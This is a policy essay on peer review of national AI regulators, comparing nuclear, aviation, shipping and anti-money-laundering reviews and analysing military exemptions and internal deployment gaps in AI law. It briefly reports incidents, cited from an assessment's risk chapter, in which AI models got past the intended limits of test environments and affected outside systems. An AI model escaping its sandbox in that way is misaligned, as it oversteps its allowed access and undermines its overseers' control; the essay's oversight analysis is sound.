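# What peer review of national AI regulators cannot see: military programs and AI used inside companies

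## What a peer review of a national AI regime examines

In a peer review of a regulator, officials or experts from other countries compare one state's laws, institutions and procedures with a standard the participating states have agreed on. Governments already accept such reviews in civil aviation and nuclear power. Some researchers want similar reviews for frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability). One reason is that governments with leading AI companies have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of those companies.

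A peer review of a national AI regime examines the regulator. Reviewers ask whether the country has a binding law on advanced AI, which public body enforces it, whether that body has the staff and technical means to do so, and how it has used its powers so far. They do not test models, and they learn about actual AI systems only through the regulator's files and staff. Their findings therefore omit any system that the regulator has no power over or does not know about. This could exclude two kinds of frontier AI: models that armed forces and intelligence services use under exemptions from civilian law, and models that companies use internally before any customer gets access.

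### How evidence travels from an AI system to a foreign reviewer

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest design for such a review, in enough detail to trace what each party would know about a given model.

The developer's engineers know the most about the model. They can examine its internals, including gradients and embeddings (numerical quantities that ordinary users never see), and some safety evaluations need this access.

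Before training a model with more than a set amount of computation (the paper's example is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), a firm would have to tell its national regulator how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The firm or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would have technical means of checking that the training ran on the declared machines. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would separately report their chip purchases and any customer training a frontier model.

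A state seeking approval would have to share only its statutes and evidence that it can enforce them reliably. The design does not require it to share filings about particular models. Reviewers might well ask to read a few case files, but they would be judging how carefully officials had handled them rather than assessing the models themselves. Even if those files were good, reviewers would not know whether there were other models without files.

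Trager and colleagues do mention one source of evidence that would not come from the regulator. The reviewing body could, as an optional task, track where AI chips are and who owns them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to track nuclear material. A country with many chips and very few declared training runs would then have to explain the mismatch.

A system-level inspection, unlike a peer review, directly examines one facility, model or deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international agency that would write safeguard standards and carry out its own monitoring and inspections. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, the most demanding model audits require access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and internal activations,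 as well as permission to retrain it.

The same review of proposals notes that government testing bodies would probably have to recognise one another's evaluation results under a treaty. This differs from peer review, because a test result describes a model, and a country can accept another's results without asking whether the other's government could make a developer act on them.

### Regulators and safety institutes

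What a peer review examines depends on what kind of public body the country has. A civilian regulator has legal authority over AI outside defence and intelligence. Depending on the statute, its officials can demand documents, refuse a licence or order a product off the market. An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests and studies advanced models, usually with the developers' agreement, and cannot compel them.

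Governments have found institutes and similar arrangements easy to create. Across the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), thirty provisions require a national authority to carry out evaluations, while twenty-three set up safety institutes, testing sandboxes, toolkits and other arrangements that impose no obligations.

Writers on the subject sometimes treat safety institutes as if they were regulators. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar suggests that the new institutes learn from the national financial intelligence units, which gave "teeth" to the recommendations of the FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a financial intelligence unit investigates suspicious transactions, whereas an institute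 that works by agreement has to ask the developer for access and may be refused. If a country had an excellent institute but no regulator, reviewers would find plenty of competence but would have no enforcement to assess.

### A certificate for countries

Trager and colleagues would assign the reviews to a new International AI Organization, which would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and AI projects to national authorities.

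States would first agree on minimum standards. Each would then write them into law and license the development and deployment of frontier models, the firms that train them, and the data centres that supply the computing power. The Organization would check that a country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. The enforcement check would follow the approach of the Financial Action Task Force, whose assessors look beyond a country's laws and rate it against 11 outcomes. This check is harder to pass, because a government can copy a template law in a few weeks but will need longer to hire people who understand a training run.

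The sanction is loss of market access. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. To keep governments from going easy on a trading partner, the paper suggests making these trade rules a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would face the political difficulty of changing the rules. The paper acknowledges that this stricter version would take more political will to launch, that one large market's exit could lead others to leave, and that software is harder to control than physical goods.

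Shankar also doubts that AI penalties could easily match those in finance. When the Financial Action Task Force puts a country on its grey or black list, capital can leave that country. Cutting a country off from advanced models or cloud computing would first require the G7 governments to agree on AI policy and data protection, and he does not suggest that they are close to agreement.

Some of the design's optional parts go further than a review of regulators. Countries too small or too poor to build a regulator could ask the Organization to monitor their firms directly, while the national government kept the power to punish. International staff would then do system-level work, but mostly in countries with little frontier AI. They would stay out of the companies that build most of it, because the proposal anticipates that large states such as the United States and China would run their own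 agencies. States could also make firm-level monitoring a condition of trade, though the proposal anticipates that this would be controversial. The most advanced AI states might also hold reserved seats on the Organization's board, as the leading nuclear states do at the IAEA, which would give the governments with the most AI to review a large say in how reviews were done.

The Organization would deal only with civilian AI, on the view that this is both more urgent and more tractable than arms control. The proposal defines civilian AI in two ways that do not quite match. One passage separates civilian from military AI by the context of application. The formal definition counts all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as defence or intelligence. A model that a company builds for the general market and an army later uses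 for planning would be civilian under the formal definition but military under the other. Anyone drafting a review standard would have to choose between the two, and the choice matters when civilian and military customers use the same commercial models.

### Why governments might prefer this to inspectors

Secrecy is the main reason a peer review examines the national regulator rather than the companies it oversees. An inspector able to judge whether a frontier model is safe would learn a good deal about how to make one, including the algorithms, data preparation and training settings. Somebody could also steal the inspector's notes. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, their methods would probably spread, and they cite the belief that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under their design, the sensitive material stays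 with the firm's own government. Some would still get out through the standards, because the people who write rules for testing frontier models must know something about building them. Trager and colleagues consider this a significant worry but caution against overstating it.

Governments would also keep some freedom over policy. The European Union, the United States and China already differ on privacy, for example, and each could keep regulating in its own way as long as it met the agreed minimum. A national regulator can act on a violation quickly, without waiting for an international body to refer it.

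Peer review is less credible than outside inspection. Hans Blix, when he was head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's regular visits, and remarked that people might put less trust in a notice saying the owner of the house had done the inspecting. In a peer review of a national AI regime, the country still does its own inspecting, and the reviewers ask how it does so. This is useful, especially if the reviewers know the field, but they don't inspect the AI systems themselves.

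### The nearest working example

A limited search found no government or international body that had adopted peer review of AI regimes by late 2026. The search did not cover schemes at the Council of Europe, the OECD or the European Union, so the finding is weak.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a United Nations scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report, and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Testing bodies from several countries had already run joint evaluations of models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion of that summer's meetings broadly agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes. Such evaluation is different from a peer review, in which one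 state examines another's regulator.

The closest approach to a regime-level review in practice is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Its co-leads were Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the Trager proposal. Experts, not governments, conducted the assessment, and its published method has no stage at which a government submits files, answers questions or comments on a draft. The writing group came largely from Chinese institutions, and China is among the countries assessed. The document states that its writers speak for no country and that its results should not be read as a ranking.

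The method divides readiness into six dimensions, which are split into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions. Researchers answered each question for each country from public information, mainly laws, official gazettes and announcements by authorities, as things stood on 31 August 2026. For actions such as enforcement, they accepted records from the start of 2024. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. There are no weights or total scores. On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to make them, and a published record of an authority receiving or handling a specific AI incident. Six of the 24 countries reached tier A or S.

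The paper treats the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of all ratings that fall in those tiers. It also lists the strongest and weakest indicator in each dimension, with the number of countries that reached those tiers on each.

| Dimension | Share in tiers S and A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Government's own AI governance and resources (7) |
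| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Continuous risk monitoring (16) | Registration, auditing and anomaly detection (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Participation in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
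| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries score best on writing standards, monitoring general risks and attending international meetings. They score worst on measures that would help a regulator learn about a particular system: registers, incident reports and control over deployment. High-income countries score better overall than the rest, though the sample includes only three lower-middle- and low-income countries.

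A "no" in this scheme means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they list. An effective regulator that publishes little will look worse than a mediocre one that publishes a lot. Peer reviewers could correct for this by asking to see unpublished material. The assessment does at least have separate questions for regulators and safety institutes. A country with a safety institute but no regulator or coordinating authority would be placed in the second-lowest tier on the indicator for regulatory machinery.

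The appendix has no question about internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it. Three related questions cover whether there are arrangements for safety assessment before deployment or review before release, whether high-risk or frontier systems need approval, licensing or filing for deployment, and whether developers publish records of testing or mitigation before deployment. A country could earn a "yes" on all three with rules that first apply when a product goes on sale. The score would not show whether the country's law also counts use inside the company as deployment.

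The omission is a little surprising, because the document's own risk chapter describes harm that arose before any product reached customers. It cites incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got past the intended limits of test environments and affected real systems outside. The questions on incident reporting might reveal such an event afterwards, if the country's law requires the company to report it.

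The paper describes military uses of AI as an important part of the subject, with safety and security risks, but excludes them as outside its research focus. None of the 130 questions covers what a country's AI law exempts, so a country that excluded its entire defence sector could get ratings identical to those of a country that excluded nothing.

### Three ways for a system to escape

Suppose a team of foreign reviewers arrives in a country with a carefully drafted AI law and a competent regulator. Their report might leave out a frontier AI system in that country for any of three reasons. The cases below are invented.

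The defence ministry has hired a company to adapt a frontier model for sorting intercepted messages. The AI law contains a national-security exemption, which removes military, defence or intelligence activity from its scope. The system is therefore *outside the remit*, meaning that the regulator has no legal authority over it. The reviewers can read the exemption and note that it is broad, but they cannot tell from it how many such systems the ministry runs.

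A company finished training a model in January, and its staff began using it to write software and run experiments. The company put the model on sale in September. The law covers a model from the day it exists, but the company only has to notify the regulator when it offers the model to customers. For eight months the regulator had the authority to act but didn't know the model existed, which makes the model *unseen by the regulator* for that period. The reviewers give the regulator high marks because it opened the file on time in September and kept it in good order.

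A second company reported everything to the regulator, including tests showing that a new model could break into well-defended computer networks. The regulator made the company strengthen the model's safeguards before release. But the country's trade secrets law forbids the regulator to show the company's file to foreigners, and one member of the review team comes from a rival state. The reviewers see only a short summary with the results removed, so this model is *unseen by the reviewer*.

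Some of these cases are more worrying than others. A public body with legal powers knew of the danger from the hacking model and dealt with it, but other countries can be less confident in the outcome. The ministry's system may have competent supervisors, though neither the regulator nor the reviewers can vouch for them. From January to September, the company's staff were using a model that nobody outside the company knew about.

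Each gap also needs a different fix. Parliament would have to narrow the exemption to bring the ministry's project under the regulator. An earlier duty to notify would be enough for the in-house model, because the regulator already has authority over it. The confidential file needs only an arrangement that lets reviewers read it without passing its secrets to their own governments, though drafting the arrangement would be easier than getting a rival government to trust it. A single model can pass through all three situations in a year if its developer uses it in-house in the spring, supplies it to an intelligence service in the summer and files confidential test results before selling it in the autumn.

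## What peer reviews of nuclear power, aviation and shipping leave out

The established reviews of nuclear, aviation and shipping regulators all exclude military activity, each in a different way. Some of the excluded activities have had serious accidents. In greenhouse-gas reporting, a field outside these schemes, researchers have estimated the size of the military share. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on international institutions as models for AI, suggests focusing less on which institution is the best analogy and more on which of their functions AI needs. The relevant function here is checking on national regulators.

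### Nuclear regulators

The closest equivalent to a peer review of AI regulators is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA has run since 2006. A government asks for a mission, usually two to three years ahead. Its regulators then assess themselves against the IAEA's safety standards, which can take nine months or longer. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) treat the mission as a check on that self-assessment. Between 12 and 21 experts, most of them regulators from other countries, come for 9 to 15 days. The IAEA consults the host when it picks the team, but nobody from the host country can join.

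The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch the regulator's staff at work. They may follow national inspectors into a power station or a hospital, where the staff should know in advance that the IAEA is observing the inspectors, not reviewing the site. The team leader tells the hosts at the start of the mission that it is neither an inspection nor an audit. Reviewers also talk to licensed companies, preferably without the regulator present, so some of their evidence does not come through the regulator.

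In October 2019 a team of 18 regulators from 14 countries spent twelve days in the United Kingdom. According to the IAEA's mission report (2019), the review covered 16 regulatory bodies and government departments, and the team watched inspections at a nuclear power plant, an industrial radiography facility, a hospital and a waste site. The team told three regulators to improve how they gave consent for high-risk work with radiation. It interviewed only a sample of the authorities, and asked the government to apply the lessons to the areas the review had not covered.

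A smaller team returned in January 2024. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) records that 19 of the original 24 recommendations could be closed. The team also found that Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Healthcare Improvement Scotland had become less able to carry out their mandates because they could not recruit and keep enough specialists. An AI regulator competing with AI companies for staff could easily have the same problem, and foreign reviewers would be well placed to notice it.

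The same document warns against using the number of recommendations to measure a country's safety or compare countries. The certificate that Trager and colleagues propose would require a pass-or-fail judgement, which the IAEA avoids making. The IAEA also cannot send a mission unless a government requests one, although NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* notes that European Union law requires member states to complete a nuclear peer review every ten years.

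The military exclusion in IRRS reviews comes from the standard that reviewers apply. IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) concerns the control of facilities and activities "utilized for peaceful purposes". The exclusion is easy to miss in the IRRS guidelines because their scope covers the bodies that supervise "all facilities and activities involving ionising radiation above exemption levels", which on its own would include a submarine's reactor.

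A "full-scope" mission therefore covers only the civilian side. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a full-scope review of "all facilities, activities and exposure situations" in China, which has nuclear weapons. The host was the civilian National Nuclear Safety Administration. The British report lists no defence body among the authorities the team met and no defence category among the facility types.

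A host can narrow the review further. If it wants to leave out particular agencies or facilities, it notifies the IAEA, which can then offer a "limited scope" mission. A review that leaves out only minor, low-risk activities still counts as full scope. The IAEA noted that its 2015 review in India covered only the regulation of power plants, not other uses of nuclear material or radioactive sources. Seven years later, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to India* (2022) listed radiation sources, also a civilian area, as an extension of the original scope.

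The host and the IAEA agree the scope of the review in writing beforehand, and the host identifies what must stay confidential. The guidelines don't list forbidden questions, so a reviewer could presumably still ask about a weapons site informally, but would have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

The other main nuclear review relies on written reports. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), each member state reports on how it has met its obligations, and the others discuss the reports at meetings no more than three years apart. The treaty applies to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to storage and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve it. This leaves out naval reactors and reactors that make plutonium for weapons, as well as many civilian facilities, such as research reactors and fuel factories on other sites.

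Other members can ask a state to clarify its report, but the treaty preserves each state's right under its own law to protect information on national security, trade secrets and personal data. The debates are confidential, and the public gets a summary that all members have agreed on.

The Joint Convention, a related 1997 treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, has a more flexible exclusion. It does not apply to waste in military programmes unless the government chooses to declare it, but it does apply once such waste passes permanently into an exclusively civilian programme.

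### Aircraft and warships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety since 1999. Its auditors work through a long list of standard questions about a country's aviation law, the staffing of its aviation authority, and how it licenses pilots, certifies aircraft, supervises airports and air traffic control, and investigates accidents. They check files, interview officials, and may visit airlines or airports to see whether the authority supervises them in practice. ICAO then scores the country, not its airlines, on how much of the required oversight it has put into effect.

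ICAO's scope comes from the treaty that created it, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). Article 3 limits the treaty to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", a category that covers aircraft used in military, customs and police services. An auditor therefore has no treaty standard for checking how an air force trains its pilots or maintains its helicopters. The article does require governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for state aircraft. ICAO's standards for air traffic services also require civilian controllers to coordinate with the military over activities that could endanger civil flights, so an auditor can ask about the civilian side of that coordination.

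The word "used" in the article has caused problems because an airliner's legal status may change if it carries troops one day and tourists the next. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* recounts a complaint by the international pilots' federation that governments were not applying the article uniformly, which could create difficulties for crews flying airliners on military, police or customs work. In 2001 the governing council of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, adopted a rule for its own purposes. As SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* quotes it, an aircraft on the civil register counts as a state aircraft if a military, customs or police service is using it, but not if it is flying a minister on other government business.

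The International Maritime Organization (IMO) made audits of its member states compulsory in 2016. Auditors examine how a government performs its duties towards ships that fly its flag, foreign ships that call at its ports, and the waters off its coast. They interview officials and look for records showing, for example, that the government surveys ships and investigates accidents. They do not certify individual ships.

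The treaties behind the audit exclude navies. The main convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, generally exempts warships and troopships. The pollution convention, MARPOL, exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, but requires each government to ensure that these ships comply as far as is reasonable and practicable. An auditor who asked how a navy interpreted "practicable" would be asking about ships the convention does not cover.

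### Reviews that look at plants and results

Some peer reviews look beyond the regulator. The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) visit a working power station and examine how its operator runs it, including maintenance, training and radiation protection. Torness nuclear power station in Scotland hosted such a team in 2018 and a follow-up in 2019, according to the UK government's response to the 2019 review of its regulators. In an IAEA Technical Safety Review, experts evaluate a plant's safety assessment and design documents. In both cases, foreign experts examine a particular plant or design at the host's invitation. A government could invite them to do something similar at an AI company without giving any international body a right of entry.

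Trager and colleagues borrow their outcome ratings from the Financial Action Task Force, but the task force reviews countries rather than banks. It grades each country's laws and institutions against its 40 recommendations, and it rates outcomes such as whether investigators bring money-laundering cases and courts confiscate the proceeds. During a visit of about two weeks, assessors ask for statistics and actual cases, and they meet officials, banks and other private firms.

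The Task Force also requires the assessed country to show that its system works. If the country cannot produce the evidence, assessors do not assume that the system is effective. An AI reviewer could apply the same rule to a regulator that has never used its powers.

Replacing peer reviewers with inspectors, who have stronger rights of access, would not by itself open military sites to review. IAEA safeguards inspectors visit nuclear facilities to verify that nobody is diverting material to weapons. During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, industrialised countries without nuclear weapons objected that inspectors might disrupt their businesses and learn their trade secrets, while competitors in nuclear-armed states would face no inspections. To reassure them, the United States offered in 1967 to accept safeguards at its own civil facilities, according to the Federal Register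 (2008). But NRC's *§ 75.2 Scope*, a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, exempts places that the US government associates with activities of "direct national security significance".

### Windscale and Mayak

The two worst nuclear accidents of the 1950s happened within two weeks of each other, at sites that made plutonium for weapons.

On 29 September 1957, at the Mayak works in the Urals, a tank of highly radioactive liquid waste exploded after its cooling system failed. The fallout contaminated thousands of square kilometres, and the Soviet authorities moved more than 10,000 people, some of them only after a year or more. The ministry that ran the weapons programme also supervised its safety, and it kept the accident secret. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in the West in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it in 1989.

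At Windscale in north-west England, operators found on 10 October that one of the site's two plutonium-producing reactors was on fire. They had been heating its graphite core to release energy that had built up there, and their instruments did not show how hot parts of the core had become. They put the fire out with water the next day. Officials banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland because of radioactive iodine. The UK Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactor and judged its safety, with no independent regulator above it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, and the public could not read it until 1988.

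These accidents make it hard to assume that a military programme will supervise itself well, but they are weaker evidence about peer review. The IAEA was only a few months old when they happened, and it did not begin reviewing national regulators until decades later. Britain had no independent inspectorate for civilian reactors either, and created one only after the fire, under a 1959 law that exempted the Authority's own sites. Nuclear engineering was also young. The worst accidents since then, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, were at civilian power stations.

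Not every excluded programme has done badly. The US Navy, whose reactors the civilian regulator does not license, says it has never had a reactor accident. It would be unreasonable to cite Mayak and ignore the Navy, even though outsiders cannot check the Navy's record as they could a civilian operator's.

The secrecy did more lasting damage than the lack of a foreign visit. For almost twenty years, engineers storing similar waste elsewhere could not learn from what had happened at Mayak. A modern review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety would not have covered the tank even if the site had been civilian, because the tank did not serve a power plant.

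### A collision over Washington

Military exclusions can also endanger civilians. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position, taken from satellite navigation, using a system called ADS-B Out. A 2019 rule change lets aircraft on sensitive defence, security, intelligence or police missions turn the signal off. The helicopter was not broadcasting the signal. At first sight, a military exemption clearly seems to have caused civilian deaths.

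The National Transportation Safety Board's final report (2026), however, found that controllers could still follow the helicopter on radar. The investigators mainly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian regulator, which had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on evidence of the danger. They also criticised the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The Army was also at fault, because the helicopter was above the route's 200-foot ceiling and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong.

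Better sharing of positions would probably have helped. The Board had recommended for years that aircraft carry equipment to receive these broadcasts as well as send them, and it found that such equipment could have warned the airliner's pilots earlier. But ending the military exemption without moving the route would have left most of the danger in place.

The regulator had much of the evidence it needed. The Board counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. A foreign auditor with no right to question the Army could, in principle, have asked the civilian regulator what it was doing with those data. An ordinary audit might not have examined a single helicopter route, but nothing in the treaty would have prevented it.

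Merchant ships above a certain size must broadcast their identity and position, but warships are exempt. In 2017, two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. The Safety Board found that the probable cause of the USS *John S. McCain* collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship. The Navy afterwards told its ships to broadcast their positions in crowded waters, which it could do without giving up the exemption.

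### Measuring an excluded share

Accidents show that something went wrong in an excluded area, but not how big the area is. Climate reporting includes a rare attempt to estimate that size.

United Nations rules for reporting greenhouse-gas emissions are lenient on armed forces. Industrialised countries have a reporting category for military fuel, but they can merge its figures with those of other categories to protect confidential information. National totals exclude emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Many other governments publish little or nothing about their military emissions.

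*Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell, 2022) puts emissions from armed forces and their suppliers at about 5.5% of the world total, with a range of 3.3% to 7%. Parkinson and Cottrell started with the few militaries that publish usable data and calculated emissions per staff member at their bases. They scaled this up by the number of military personnel in each region, then added estimates for fuel burned by vehicles, ships and aircraft, and for the industries that supply the militaries. They left out emissions caused by fighting, such as those from burning oil depots and rebuilding cities.

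Official statistics already include part of the 5.5%, so people who sometimes quote it as entirely missing overstate the gap. Most of the 5.5% comes from suppliers. A steelworks that makes armour plate, for example, already appears in its country's industrial emissions, even if nobody labels the steel as military. The armed forces' own operations account for about 1% of world emissions, and governments report some of that. The 5.5% estimate also depends on the assumption that armies that publish no data resemble those that publish some.

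The researchers could still estimate military emissions because headcounts are public, a few militaries publish their fuel use, and a litre of jet fuel emits roughly the same amount of carbon wherever it burns. An equivalent estimate for AI would need some public quantity that rises with military use. Even then, it would measure the amount of use, not its danger, and a small classified project could be more dangerous than a large one that schedules truck repairs.

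### Which parts of the comparison fit AI

These regimes offer much less guidance on AI that companies use internally. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to ban the operation of nuclear installations without a licence, and it requires safety assessments before construction and before start-up. These rules apply whether the operator sells the electricity or uses it all on site. Aircraft makers also need official permission before they fly a prototype, long before an airline takes delivery. Someone who ran a reactor for eight months before telling the regulator would be breaking the law, but the AI company in the earlier example was not. The nuclear and aviation reviews could therefore focus on how well regulators supervised what they already knew about.

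The timetable would also need to change. IRRS missions ideally follow a ten-year cycle, with a follow-up after two to four years. This is tolerable for reactors that run for decades. But an AI company may replace its best model several times before the follow-up team arrives, so a finding that the regulator was competent might apply to models that are no longer used.

The biggest difference from AI is that civilian and military reactors can be kept physically separate. A power station and a submarine reactor have different crews, and a reviewer who never sees the submarine can still form a fair view of how the country regulates the power station. The separation was never perfect. Calder Hall, a power station next to Windscale that began supplying electricity in 1956, also made plutonium for bombs. But a government can usually fence off a military reactor and give it a different supervisor.

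The same AI model can serve schoolteachers and intelligence analysts at the same time. The developer can also copy it onto a classified network, where satellites could not detect it as they might detect a new warship. Sharing a model helps reviewers in one respect, because when a civilian regulator makes a developer fix a dangerous fault, the fix may also protect the army if it uses the same version. Studying the Torness nuclear power station could not have improved a submarine in this way. But the military copy may have different safeguards, extra training, or access to weapons systems and secret data, and a file on the civilian product would not describe these differences.

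The exclusions in the older treaties are difficult to copy for AI. The Convention on Nuclear Safety defines its scope by type of plant, which works because a plant stays in one place and mostly does one job. The aviation treaty's exclusion depends on use, and governments have disagreed about how it applies even to ordinary aeroplanes, which can serve only one user at a time. If an AI law exempted any model that the armed forces used, a developer could remove its main commercial product from the regulator's authority by selling a copy to the army. If the law exempted only the military use, the regulator would keep its authority over the model but would have to supervise it without knowing what some customers did with it.

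## How AI laws exempt defence and intelligence work

The scope of a law's military exemption depends on which AI the law counts as civilian. Trager and colleagues judge whether a system is civilian by who builds it and where people use it.

A commercial model on an intelligence agency's classified network is civilian if the test is who directed its development, because no government did, but military if the test is how it is used. A translation model that a defence ministry builds and later lends to hospitals is military under the first test and civilian under the second.

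Contract work is hard to classify under both. If an agency pays a company to adapt its commercial model, specifies the result and supplies the data, lawyers could disagree about whether this amounts to "direct authority".

Legislators have mostly drawn the line by purpose or use, though they have done so in different words.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed exemption. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or public bodies market, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces this provision with the related recitals.

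The word "exclusively" keeps most commercial products under the Act. A company that sells the same face-recognition system to police forces and a spy agency must ensure that it complies, because police work is not an exempt purpose. The spy agency can still use the system for intelligence without following the Act.

The EU AI Act's exemption depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of who does it. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a private contractor that gathers intelligence for a national agency is exempt. By the same logic, soldiers who used an AI system to help police a football match would have to follow the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

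Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with systems that change purpose. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and they must make sure the system complies. The recital's last sentence, on civilian systems put to military use, is clumsy. It states that such a system "should not fall within the scope" of the Act. Read literally, this could free a product's maker from the law everywhere once an army bought the product. That can't be right, since the same recital requires makers of dual-purpose systems to comply. The Commission's reading, that only the military use is exempt, makes better sense of the text.

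A further clause exempts some AI that runs abroad. If an ally uses AI on its own servers to analyse satellite pictures and sends the results to a European defence ministry, the Act does not apply to the AI system as long as nobody markets or deploys it in the EU and the ministry uses the results only for exempt purposes.

Peacekeeping is harder to classify. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether soldiers who scanned faces during a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be pursuing a military purpose. It also asked about civilian staff on such a mission. These questions are only partly resolved in the final text. Recital 24 lists humanitarian work among the uses that bring a military system under the Act, but the recital also bases the military exclusion on the EU's common defence policy, which includes humanitarian and peacekeeping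 tasks.

The first major revision of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the exclusion in Article 2(3). It postponed many of the Act's duties, amended two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

### Systems and models

The exclusion refers only to "AI systems". This could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the parts that let people use it, such as the interface. Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, so a reviewer visiting a national regulator in Paris or Madrid would also need to go to Brussels for the main files on frontier models.

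Two other exclusions in the same article, both about research, cover "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently could have named models in the defence exclusion if they had wanted to. On a plain reading, the defence exclusion does not remove the duties on models.

This makes little difference for a model on general sale, because the model isn't exclusively military. It would matter if a company trained a general-purpose model and supplied it only to defence ministries. The AI Office could cite the wording and demand the company's documentation. The ministries could cite the start of Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security "in any event". They could also argue that it would be odd to exempt a military system but regulate the model inside it.

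The textual argument is good, but relying on it would be unwise, because a court might well read the missing word into the text if a government objected on national security grounds. Until a court decides, a peer reviewer should ask the AI Office whether it claims authority over such models and whether it has ever tried to use that authority.

The Act requires the developer of a highly capable model to report serious incidents, but it is unclear about what happens when an incident occurs during an army's exempt use. Secrecy law may forbid the army from telling the developer about the incident, or the developer from telling the AI Office.

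### Exemptions outside the European Union

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but only on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

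Negotiators of the EU AI Act had considered a narrower national security exemption. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, cite a December 2023 draft that exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. The adopted text omits the word "essential". Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion and still binds its members.

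The treaty also requires members to report periodically to one another, so it could provide a basis for peer review. The reports must cover how members apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. A state could also describe its intelligence work in them, but it is not required to.

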